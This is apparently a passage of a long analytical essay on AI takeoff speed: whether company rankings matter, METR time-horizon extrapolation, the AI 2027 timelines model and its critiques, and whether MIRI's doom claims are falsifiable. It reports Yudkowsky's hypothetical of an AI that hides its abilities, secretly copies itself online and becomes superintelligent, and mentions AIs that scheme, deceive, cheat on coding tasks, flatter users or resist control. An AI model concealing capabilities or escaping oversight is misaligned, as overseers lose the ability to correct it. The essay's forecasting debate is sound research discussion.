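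Even the ranking of companies may be useless if superintelligence requires a new method. SSI had no product when Sutskever spoke to Patel, so it was not on any leaderboard, but he thought it had enough computing power to prove its ideas. He noted that AlexNet needed only two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. SSI had raised $3 billion, and its rivals had much more but spent a lot of it on serving customers and building products. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

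Sutskever's examples show that a small team can discover an important method, but not that the team can stay ahead once others know about the method. He agreed that more computing power helps to build the best system, especially when everyone is using the same approach.

### Whether the models in between change the outcome

Even if luck and timing mostly decide which model ranks first, they have less influence on how capable the best models are. If AI takes over AI research, a sudden step could begin once it does the work well enough for each advance to speed up the next. When that happens depends on how good the best models are, whichever company makes them. The intermediate models would also cause the step, because each generation would do part of the research behind the next.

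In his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky sketched a path of this kind. He imagined an AI that helps with a dozen experiments inside DeepMind, including building smaller AIs. The company then has the next generation of the AI work on itself, and the result is substantially better at rebuilding AIs. The excited researchers give it ten times as much computing power. It builds something far more general, which realises that it should hide its abilities from people, makes a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility. The takeoff in his example is sudden for everyone outside the company, but it still depends on every model along the way.

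He also argued that a slightly weaker AI can come first and make little difference. The weaker system might not be the one whose exciting results persuade a company's board to invest $100 million. If impact increased gradually with each added idea, a forerunner of Amazon with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas should now be worth about a tenth as much as Amazon, and he couldn't think of one. He made the same point about Bitcoin, which had no predecessor that used all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

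These examples are a good reason to doubt that an almost superintelligent AI would have almost the same effect as a superintelligent one. But they are also a reason to pay attention to the order of the competitors, because if having 95% of the ideas brings less than 10% of the reward, it matters a great deal who gets the last 5% first.

The case for irrelevance is stronger if the step comes from a new method to which today's models contribute little. But even then, today's models may affect what a later superintelligence can do. Byrnes expects that by the time of the step the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. He thinks this would make it much more plausible that AI could survive and rebuild without people. Companies are buying many of those chips to train and run language models, which he considers a dead end.

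Christiano has suggested that weaker AI could also change the outcome by leaving a hostile superintelligence fewer unused opportunities to gain power, such as profitable investments or computers with poor security. Slightly weaker AI systems that served people's interests could already have made those investments and secured those computers.

Byrnes replies that a superintelligence may find plenty of opportunities in a world where mediocre AIs can find no more. He imagines mediocre AGIs spreading around the world for five years, and thinks a superintelligence could still outbid or crush all of them when it arrived. He argues that dividing the rise in capability into three or five steps wouldn't change this, because at least one step would be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything that came before.

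Whether this reply works depends on the number of steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence is a million times as capable as today's AI on some measure. Three equal steps would each multiply capability by 100, five by about 16, and a hundred by only 1.15. An AI that is 15% more capable than its many competitors might find few opportunities that they had missed. Byrnes considers that degree of gradualism implausible, while Christiano expects something like it. The disagreement about intermediate models is therefore largely the original disagreement about takeoff, and the rest of the argument depends on premise 1 being true.

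### How a three-month lead could grow

Shapira also believes in a sudden takeoff, but in *Live Q&A*, an April 2026 broadcast, he drew nearly the opposite conclusion about rankings. A viewer asked about open models, which anyone can download, catching up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shapira said that open models usually lag by between three and twelve months. He thought the leading companies could still make healthy profits in a normal economy, as the large cloud-computing companies do. But once the leader's AI starts to build its own successors, he expects a rival three months behind to have no chance, because "your three months will turn into infinity."

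Suppose that two laboratories progress at the same pace, with one three months ahead, until the leader's models become good enough to speed up its research tenfold. The rival needs another three months to reach that level, and in that time the leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, the lead grows from less than 4 points to more than 37. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and GPT-6 Astra.

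On these assumptions, rankings matter most just before the turn, but this result depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows how the leader's advantage, measured when the rival's research also speeds up, varies with those inputs.

| Lead at the start | Leader's speed | Rival's speed before it reaches the same level | Time the rival needs | Leader's advantage, in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
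| 3 months | 10× | 1× | 3 months | 30 months |
| 3 months | 10× | 3× | 1 month | 10 months |
| 3 months | 1.9× | 1× | 3 months | 5.7 months |
| 7 weeks | 10× | 1× | 7 weeks | 16 months |

METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, and an acceleration of that size would not quite double the lead. A tenfold acceleration could turn even a seven-week lead, roughly GPT-6 Astra's over Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, into more than a year of progress.

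The 30-month result holds only if the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, researchers publish papers and change jobs, and competitors can study released models. In the table's second row, the rival copies enough to move at three times the ordinary speed, and the leader's final advantage falls by two thirds. Patel asked Sutskever what would happen after one company found the right approach. Sutskever said that others wouldn't immediately know how it worked, but they would know that something different was possible. He said that in the past, one company has made an advance and another has scrambled to produce something similar.

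Patel objected that an AI able to learn like a person could change this pattern. The first company to have one could have copies of it learn every job in the economy, then combine what they had learned. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that things would go differently. He expected several such AIs to appear at roughly the same time, and companies to specialise in different fields. A rival would have little reason to spend heavily on learning what another company's AI already does very well.

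The example also assumes that both laboratories have enough computing power for the same acceleration. If the rival had more chips and could speed up 15-fold, it would start 30 months of progress behind the leader but gain five months on it every month, so it would catch up after six months. Ranking companies by computing power might then be a better guide than ranking their models.

With equal resources, the rival reaches every level three months after the leader, however fast both are moving, so the lead measured in time doesn't grow. For three months to become infinity, as Shapira put it, the leader has to do something in that time that stops the rival from following. If progress levels off at some limit, the rival reaches that limit three months later and the gap disappears.

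*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes such a race between an American company and a Chinese rival. The rival steals one of the leader's models but has less computing power, and the closeness of the race affects the American decision about whether to slow down. A lead can therefore matter for what it lets a company do safely, as well as for who wins. Even Byrnes thinks that a group far enough ahead could use its lead to test the new kind of AI step by step, if it kept the algorithm secret. He estimates that this would smooth the takeoff by months at best.

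Byrnes and *AI 2027* both expect the world to change radically within months. But Byrnes points out that the scenario in *AI 2027* requires millions of person-years of research to make progress that he thinks would take at most 30 person-years. In the scenario, AI systems do most of that research, so it matters who has the best ones. If Byrnes's estimate is right, a small group could do the research itself without a leading language model.

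### Warnings from weaker systems

Intermediate models could also matter because people could learn from them. Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a gradual takeoff would make it obvious that an AI revolution was under way before the situation became desperate. Researchers could test how AIs slightly below human level behaved, and governments would have time to get involved. Christiano also expects extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things are already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out".

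Yudkowsky doubts that people would react so usefully. In comments to Christiano, which the two published during the Covid pandemic, he pointed out that Covid was fairly smooth and predictable. Yet regulators kept to their leisurely pace, and nobody rushed to build more factories once rich countries had most of the vaccine they needed. He thought Christiano was imagining that other people would behave like the small community already worried about AI. He also expected developers to misread some warnings. If an early AI learned to avoid behaviour that its operators could recognise as bad, they would probably be pleased, even though it might only have learned what they could detect.

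SSI's original plan was to build superintelligence directly, without releasing weaker products, so that competitive pressure wouldn't distort its decisions. By the time of his conversation with Patel, Sutskever had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually. He argued that "you've got to be showing the thing" because people find it very hard to imagine future AI from an essay.

He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and fierce competitors would start to work together on safety. His evidence was a first small step towards such cooperation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said he had predicted about three years earlier. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and fixed the failures they found.

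Covid shows that a visible and predictable danger doesn't guarantee a good response. Warnings can still be useful, since governments did obtain vaccines, and even a slow response can be better than none. A warning's value also depends on how much time follows it. A takeoff in the next year or two would begin before anything like Christiano's four-year doubling of output had happened, so people who expect a takeoff that soon can't assume that society will already have adapted.

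Byrnes raises a more basic problem, that the weaker systems may be the wrong kind of AI. He expects the new AI to be obscure and unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, and thinks its developers probably won't release it before then. He also expects it to be much more inclined to scheme and deceive than language models. Tests of its abilities would quickly go out of date, because it would keep learning and might later understand what it had missed during the test. If he is right, experience with language models would be poor preparation for it, although that experience would still show how companies and governments respond to powerful AI.

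### What is worth following

Byrnes also thinks attention to language models can do harm. Campaigns to slow down AI mostly criticise language models, and researchers trying to replace those models can present themselves as allies because they dislike the models too. He believes these researchers are sincere, but he considers their work the most dangerous kind of AI research. This argument depends on his view that language models can't become superintelligent. If they can, or if they can do the research that produces their successors, the campaigns have the right target.

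He recommends preparing for the new method while it still looks irrelevant, by studying how the brain works. So even the strongest argument for ignoring today's leading models supports paying attention to a different kind of intermediate system.

The argument holds only as a narrow claim about prediction. While the sudden step is still years away, knowing which model ranks first gives almost no indication of who will reach superintelligence, whether the step comes from a new method or from AI that does AI research. The claim that intermediate models don't change the outcome is plausible only if a new method makes them obsolete, and even then they may affect how much hardware is available and how prepared people are. The claim that attention to them is wasted is weaker still, because tracking how capable the best models are can help people judge when AI might take over AI research.

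If AI research causes the step, the order of the companies matters more as the step gets closer. But public rankings may at the same time become less useful, because a company whose best model is speeding up its research has a reason to keep that model private. Outsiders would then need to know what each company was running internally and how much computing power it had, which leaderboards don't show.

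## Why early data fit both a steady and an accelerating curve

Anyone forecasting when AI will take over AI research has to extend a trend such as METR's time horizons. The date depends heavily on whether that trend is steady or accelerating, but the first year or two of measurements can hardly show which.

### A gap smaller than the error bars

Suppose an AI's time horizon doubles every four months on one curve. On another, the first doubling also takes four months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

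| Months from now | Steady | Accelerating | Next doubling on the accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 4 months |
| 12 | 8× | about 10× | 2.8 months |
| 24 | 64× | about 415× | 1.6 months |
| 36 | 512× | nearly 4 million× | 12 days |

A horizon that starts at two hours reaches 16 hours after a year on the steady curve and 21 on the accelerating one. METR's confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes both values. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, and the curves take two years to differ by that much.

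A forecaster usually has results for several models, so some of the errors average out. But the forecaster also has to estimate the starting rate from the same data. A steady curve that doubles every three and a half months also reaches 10× after a year, and it is never more than 13% above the accelerating curve before then. Over two years, a steady curve that matches the accelerating one at both ends differs from it by at most a factor of two in between. Someone who sees a year of accelerating data could therefore easily conclude that progress is steady and a little faster than expected.

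The later values also depend on how much faster each doubling is than the one before, which early data barely constrain. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before instead of 10% less, the horizon after one year is 9.8 times its starting value instead of 10.4 times. After three years, it is about 39,000 times instead of nearly four million.

### What an infinite horizon means

The doubling times on the accelerating curve are 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. They add up to

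4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 40 months. The 50th would take about 17 hours and the 100th about five minutes. No company can train and test a new model that quickly, so the formula stops describing real progress well before month 40. It can only approximate the earlier part of the curve.

A time horizon could still become infinite without the model having unlimited ability. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, so if a model succeeds more than half the time at every length, its horizon is infinite by definition.

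METR's formula shows how this could happen. A model that completes 95% of one-minute tasks, with the slope of 0.86 used earlier, has a horizon of 31 minutes. If its success rate on one-minute tasks stays the same but the slope halves, so that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer, the horizon becomes 16 hours. If the slope halves again, the horizon is about seven working years. Over the same two steps, the model's success rate on eight-hour tasks also improves a lot, from 9% to 57% to 83%, but far less than the horizon does.

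### The timelines model behind AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario came out in April 2025 with several supporting forecasts. One of these, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

Their simpler model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that growth would slow. Nikola Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The accelerating option is the curve from the example with a slightly slower start, so it reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, in December 2028. The model then added the effect of AI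 speeding up research, which made even the "steady" option accelerate.

Jurkovic's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years. The table shows when AI would reach each horizon under their central values, before adjusting for AI's help with research or for cost and speed.

| Horizon needed | Steady | Accelerating |
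|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The requirements differ by a factor of 80, which moves the date by 28 months on the steady curve but by only eight months on the accelerating one.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the model, arguing that the choice of curve largely decided the result and had little justification. On the accelerating curve, the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the starting doubling time and the 10% reduction. That date would be the same even if AI's horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, while the steady curve's forecast would be delayed by more than 13 years. The blogger also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted past progress poorly.

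In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), Lifland and his colleagues blamed the poor fit largely on a bug in how the code estimated AI's help with research. AI should have made research 1.9 times as fast halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code put the figure at 3.1. When the model was run backwards, the same bug implied that early AI tools had slowed research down. After they fixed it, the accelerating curve matched the past well. The steady curve matched the earliest AI models less well, because its 4.5-month doubling time was shorter than the historical one. They admitted that the good match was partly luck, since they hadn't tested their forecasting model against the past before publishing it.

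Fixing the bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. That fix and other corrections, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the model's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters replied to the nanosecond example that a model with a much shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on the AI's ability, not the date. This is a reasonable answer, but the forecast still depends on today's doubling time, which they had estimated at between 2.5 and 9 months. With the 10% reduction, the horizon becomes infinite in April 2027 if the doubling time is 2.5 months and in September 2032 if it is 9 months.

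They agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the data. In one comparison, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

### Why Lifland still expects acceleration

Lifland grew more confident after the critique that growth will accelerate. In the *Response* he says he should have given acceleration more than 45%, and in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he put it at about 90%. The 90% covers everything from strong acceleration to curves that hardly bend. If each doubling in the earlier example took 1% less time than the one before, the horizon after three years would be about 670 times its starting value, compared with 512 times on the steady curve.

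His first main reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and the horizon can only become infinite at a finite level of development if it grows faster than exponentially at some point. His second is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs few new skills for a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires many separate pieces of knowledge. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long jobs than of short ones.

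If the argument from infinite horizons is right, acceleration must come eventually, but the argument doesn't show when. The *Response* grants that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland guesses that strong acceleration will start once horizons reach weeks or months. In May 2026, METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so if Lifland is right, the data up to then would provide little evidence about the acceleration he expects.

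Lifland told AXRP that his belief in eventual acceleration "is not that sensitive to exactly what we observe now". The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland replied that forecasts will unavoidably depend on intuition until people agree on which trend to extrapolate and what its levels mean.

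### The revised model

The forecasters replaced their model at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. The time horizon no longer depends directly on the date, so its growth can slow if companies add chips and researchers more slowly.

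With Lifland's central settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the steady one. The new model, which also uses an accelerating curve, predicts December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference between the accelerating versions come from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before a superhuman coder arrives. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds a year, and including the computing power that experiments need adds another. The remaining year comes from revised estimates of other quantities. New horizon measurements account for only about 0.6 of a year, so the forecast changed mainly because the model changed.

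### Three explanations for the faster trend since 2024

METR's doubling time for models released since 2024 is less than half its figure for the whole series since 2019. One explanation is that the trend has been accelerating all along and will keep accelerating. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, considers it plausible but unlikely that this is the upturn expected a year or two before horizons go to infinity. In 2025 he had pointed out that new METR results seemed consistent with the scenario's accelerating curve. The *Response* later called those results minor evidence, mostly about how fast horizons were doubling and less about whether the doublings were speeding up.

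Kokotajlo leans instead towards the explanation that the slope changed once. Around 2024, companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They used it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He points out that progress on other benchmarks sped up too, which the argument about infinite horizons gives no reason to expect. The Epoch Capabilities Index also fits a single change, since its growth rate nearly doubled around April 2024 and has stayed roughly constant since. The timing matches only loosely, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, later that year.

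Even if the slope changed only once, the faster rate might not last. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by another 83%, and a third multiplies it by more than five. Kokotajlo therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average from about the end of 2025. Most later estimates still put the doubling time at around four months, a much faster pace than that average. But they cover long periods, so they might not reflect a recent change in either direction.

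Noise and METR's choice of tasks could also explain part of the speed-up. The rate since 2024 is based on only a few models, and METR's January revision of its tasks made the recent trend steeper even though the models were largely the same. If difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, as Fithian found, rapid growth through that range would also exaggerate the speed-up. Kokotajlo also mentions that, under METR's method, a model can improve on some tasks and get a lower horizon as a result.

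These explanations are compatible, but a single change of slope has the most support from outside METR's data. Noise and task selection may explain why the change looks so large on METR's chart.

How long the faster rate lasts could matter almost as much as whether the curve accelerates. Kokotajlo used the new model to forecast an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model gives 2029 with his accelerating curve, 2030 with a steady curve that has a four-month doubling time, and 2034 with a steady curve at the long-run rate.

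### What would tell them apart

The most direct test is to keep measuring horizons. In the two-curve example, after a year, the next doubling takes 2.8 months if growth is accelerating and four months if it is steady. If the recent speed-up was temporary, the doubling time should return to six or seven months. But with error bars as wide as those for Claude Mythos Preview, the accelerating and steady curves take two years to differ by as much as the uncertainty in a single measurement.

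By then, the tasks would be extremely long. From a horizon of 16 hours, two years of steady growth would bring the horizon to about six months of work, and two years of accelerating growth would bring it to more than three years of work. Timing one person on a six-month task takes six months. METR could estimate the times instead, but then the answer would depend on those estimates. Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons because of the cost, and that nobody would then be able to tell whether growth was steady or accelerating. METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people still costs more as tasks get longer.

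Researchers could get evidence sooner from the slope of each model's success curve, which METR could check with every new model without using tasks that take years. Lifland expects the curve to flatten as AI gets better at long tasks, though he told AXRP that this may not be happening yet. If METR's typical slope halved, 50% horizons would be about 25 times as long as 80% horizons, up from about 5 times.

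OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks are weak evidence of such a change. The slope of a logistic curve fitted to them fell from about 1.0 in March 2026 to about 0.66 in October, although each curve rests on only two points. A flatter slope supports Lifland's theory only if models remain as reliable on short tasks, because lower reliability on those tasks would also flatten the curve.

To test whether reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, outsiders would need to know how much computing power companies use for it and how much performance improves as a result. The companies already have this information and could publish it. Otherwise, forecasters may have to wait a year or two to see whether the trend slows.

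The effect of task selection should be the quickest to check. METR could run its new tasks on the older models that are still available, which would probably take months. Kokotajlo also wants other benchmark developers to record how long their tasks take people and how skilled those people are, so forecasters could compare trends across independent sets of tasks.

He would prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers instead. He imagines a careful study every six months, but a useful trend would take several years to build. These studies have also become harder to run. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said that people no longer want to work without AI for the comparison.

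### Steady trends can end too

Forecasters who extend a straight line face the same difficulty. A good fit shows that growth was steady during the measurement period, but the same measurements may also fit a curve that is about to level off. An example is an S-shaped curve that starts by doubling about every four months but can never exceed 200 times its starting value.

| Months from now | Steady | Levelling off |
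|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8× | 7.7× |
| 24 | 64× | 49× |
| 36 | 512× | 144× |

After a year, this curve is even closer to the steady curve than the accelerating one is. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, and their forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

Steady growth in horizons has also depended on rapid growth in computing power and research staff. Lifland told AXRP that these inputs can't keep growing this fast for many more years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then. If they grow half as fast after the first year of the example, and the doubling time rises to eight months as a result, the horizon after three years is 64 times its starting value instead of 512 times.

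The AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's series starts in 2019, so in late 2026 the rule supports extending it into the mid-2030s. The faster rate began only around 2024, so by the same rule it should last until about 2029.

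## The charge that the view cannot be tested in the short run

Forecasters can eventually measure whether growth is steady or accelerating, but a sudden jump may give them nothing to measure beforehand. Some critics therefore call the sudden-takeoff view unfalsifiable. Others apply the word to Yudkowsky's whole case that superintelligence would kill everyone, of which the takeoff is only one part. Critics also mean different things by "unfalsifiable".

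### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

The sudden-takeoff view is falsifiable in principle, because some observations would count against it. If AI took fifteen years to get from human level to superintelligence and transformed the economy along the way, the view would clearly be wrong. The claim that "AI could one day become superintelligent" comes close to being unfalsifiable, since a sceptic could wait for centuries without refuting it.

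A claim is untestable in advance if nothing people observe before the event counts for or against it. The sudden-takeoff view comes close to this if its defenders treat any speed of progress before the takeoff as consistent with their view.

Finally, a claim may be indistinguishable from a particular rival, at least up to some date, because both predict the same observations. This depends on the rival:

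| Rival to a sudden takeoff | What would tell them apart | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress soon stalls | Whether the best models keep improving | Within a year or two |
| Gradual takeoff | Whether AI transforms the economy before it becomes superintelligent | Probably in the last few years before superintelligence |
| Steady progress that never turns upward | Only the jump itself | Not before it happens |

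The best models have kept improving, which counts against a stall, but Christiano expected that as much as Yudkowsky did.

### Barnett's complaint about MIRI

In May 2024, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), whose objective was to shut down the development of advanced AI. Matthew Barnett replied in the comments that MIRI's researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom", which made their theories appear unfalsifiable to him.

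Barnett meant that the theories could not be tested in advance. He wanted "novel" predictions from MIRI, meaning ones that other people didn't make. He also objected to MIRI's confidence. He believed that several people there put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that anyone that sure of the outcome should be able to use the same understanding to predict something that happens before it.

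In his summary, MIRI's argument has four steps. The only one about takeoff is that an AGI would rapidly improve itself until it could do almost anything physically possible. The other three are that the AGI would be a single agent with its own long-term goals, that those goals would give no weight to people, and that it would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky has answered such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points along the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, because the points along the way are usually easier to forecast. Other commenters gave examples in Yudkowsky's favour. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. Similarly, anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without being able to predict its moves.

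Endpoints can be easier to predict, but in these examples people have a well-tested reason for their confidence. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched huge numbers of atoms decay, and they can also predict from it that about half of any large sample will be gone after a minute. Barnett accepted a similar example from chemistry, where the final state of a reaction is easier to predict than the stages before it, but said he had seen no comparable reason to expect a particular endpoint for AGI. He also objected that the chess example assumes a contest between two sides with opposite aims. The chess example is also weak when applied to the takeoff debate because it concerns who would win, not how suddenly the stronger player would appear.

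Another commenter proposed a reasonable standard. Someone who knows how a process will end can usually predict something on the way that is specific to their theory, though not everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then, though perhaps not its colour. Climate forecasts for 2100 almost always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

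By this standard, Yudkowsky should be able to predict something about the period before takeoff that his theory implies and a gradualist's doesn't, but he doesn't have to predict next year's benchmark scores. He has given one such prediction, that world output will keep growing at about 5% a year until the end. This distinguishes his view from Christiano's, but not from the view that no takeoff is coming.

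A commenter called TurnTrout added an argument from probability. MIRI's researchers seemed to have grown more confident over time, and if some observation caused this, the opposite observation should have made them less confident. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance and is waiting for a test with two equally likely results. If one result would raise the figure to 60%, the other must lower it to 40%. Otherwise the person already expects to end up more confident, and 50% was too low. So either the theory was testable all along or the extra confidence didn't come from observation.

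One commenter replied that mathematicians learn new things without observing anything. TurnTrout accepted this, having meant only empirical evidence. Another commenter had become more pessimistic partly by watching other people reason badly about AI, and predicted that researchers would still have no clear theory of how to align it. That is a real prediction, but it is about researchers rather than takeoff. TurnTrout's argument does apply to takeoff, because people who would have dismissed slow progress in language models as irrelevant can't count fast progress as evidence for their view.

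### The Mechanize essay

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 in an essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, so they have a commercial interest in how people see the risks of AI. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, so that people cannot test it on earlier systems. As in Barnett's earlier complaint, the objection is that the theory cannot be tested in advance. They also raise the possibility that Yudkowsky and Soares's claims have always been vague enough to fit any observation, which would make them unfalsifiable in principle.

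Most of the essay concerns AI motives. The book's central claim is that current training methods produce AIs with alien preferences, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence, including cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognisably human, so they fit a theory of human-like motives better.

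This reply is hard to reconcile with the essay's title. If the behaviour of current models is evidence against alien motives, then the theory does make predictions about current models, and those predictions are turning out to be wrong. Barnett and colleagues can still object that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away each failure. But that objection concerns how two people defend the theory, and someone else could defend it more strictly.

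A shorter part of the essay deals with takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They say engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp divide, since most technologies develop incrementally. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar range, where they are strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others.

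Here they say that the book gives no good reason for a sudden change, not that the claim can't be tested. They suggest a test themselves. If AIs spend years in that middle range, growing gradually harder to control, people will be able to see that the divide wasn't sharp.

Evidence against a sudden takeoff wouldn't refute the book's main claim, though. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to dragons that people try to enslave, and say it wouldn't matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison because dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth would matter. But if the speed of takeoff doesn't matter much, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a decade of gradual progress would show that they were wrong about takeoff and leave open whether AI is dangerous.

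### Whether the charge applies equally to both sides

Daniel Kokotajlo, who describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, discussed the 2024 complaint with Barnett in person and then replied in the same thread. He argued that falsifiability is symmetric between two theories. Calling one unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as its rival, which makes the rival equally unfalsifiable. A critic can still prefer the rival, but needs other reasons, such as how plausible each theory was to begin with. He thinks MIRI's theories and the more hopeful ones make the same predictions until it is more or less too late. He considers this unfortunate for everyone, but not a reason to think MIRI's theories are false.

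Martin Randall, another commenter, answered that falsifiability isn't symmetric, and compared the claim that Jesus will return with the claim that he won't. A return tomorrow would refute the second claim, but another ordinary day would refute neither. Randall was defending the usual definition, that a theory is falsifiable if an empirical test could contradict it. By that definition, one sudden takeoff would refute "a sudden takeoff will never happen", but no amount of waiting could refute "a sudden takeoff will happen one day".

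Kokotajlo replied that each ordinary day is slight evidence against a return, because people who expect one must think there is some chance of it happening that day. The same reasoning applies to takeoff. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely. Under the first, takeoff has a 5% chance of happening in each of the next ten years, or 50% in all. Under the second, it never happens. After ten years without a takeoff, the probability of the first theory should fall from 50% to 33%. This works only because the first theory includes a probability for each year, so the same ten years would not count against a theory with no dates.

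Kokotajlo also pointed out that scientists rarely reject a theory because of one observation. A writer in Scientific American similarly argued that scientists go by the weight of the evidence, not by one or a few results.

Randall's point about vague theories was stronger. If someone says that the sky could be any colour, no observation of the sky could contradict them. In Kokotajlo's terms, such a theory is still testable against a bolder one, because a rival who predicted blue would gain support relative to it if the sky were blue. Whether Kokotajlo's symmetry argument works for takeoff therefore depends on what defenders of the sudden view predict for the period before takeoff.

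If they extend the same straight lines as everyone else, as Yudkowsky said he was liable to do, a successful trend forecast favours neither side. If they say that anything might happen before the jump, the trend forecaster gains. Suppose a defender considers every rise between 0 and 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index equally likely next year, and a trend forecaster gives a 60% chance to a rise of between 12 and 18 points. If the rise falls in that range, the trend forecaster gave it three times as much probability as the defender did. The defender could, however, adopt the better near-term forecast and go on expecting a jump, so the trend forecaster's success is weak evidence about the jump itself. (Christiano and Byrnes have tried to put numbers on how weak.)

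Another commenter compared MIRI to physicists, who correctly predicted the Higgs boson but seem to have been wrong that a theory called supersymmetry would explain its mass. MIRI could likewise have been right that AI would matter enormously and wrong about how it would develop. Kokotajlo thought he agreed, but said it frustrated him when people dismissed MIRI's views as unfalsifiable. As he tells it, MIRI said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and everyone else denied both claims. Once the evidence had persuaded them that AGI was coming, they called the claim that it would kill everyone unfalsifiable.

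Randall looked at MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, to see how testable its early claims were. He extracted several predictions, including that an AI can make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. He thought they had aged very well, but pointed out that nothing could have refuted them at the time. If Claude had lacked charisma in 2025, a later AI could still have had it.

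Kokotajlo thinks talk of falsifiability is most useful for judging people. Fortune tellers and pundits often avoid predictions that could embarrass them, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. He ranked MIRI above the average intellectual on this measure but below some others who work on AI risk, and thought both he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

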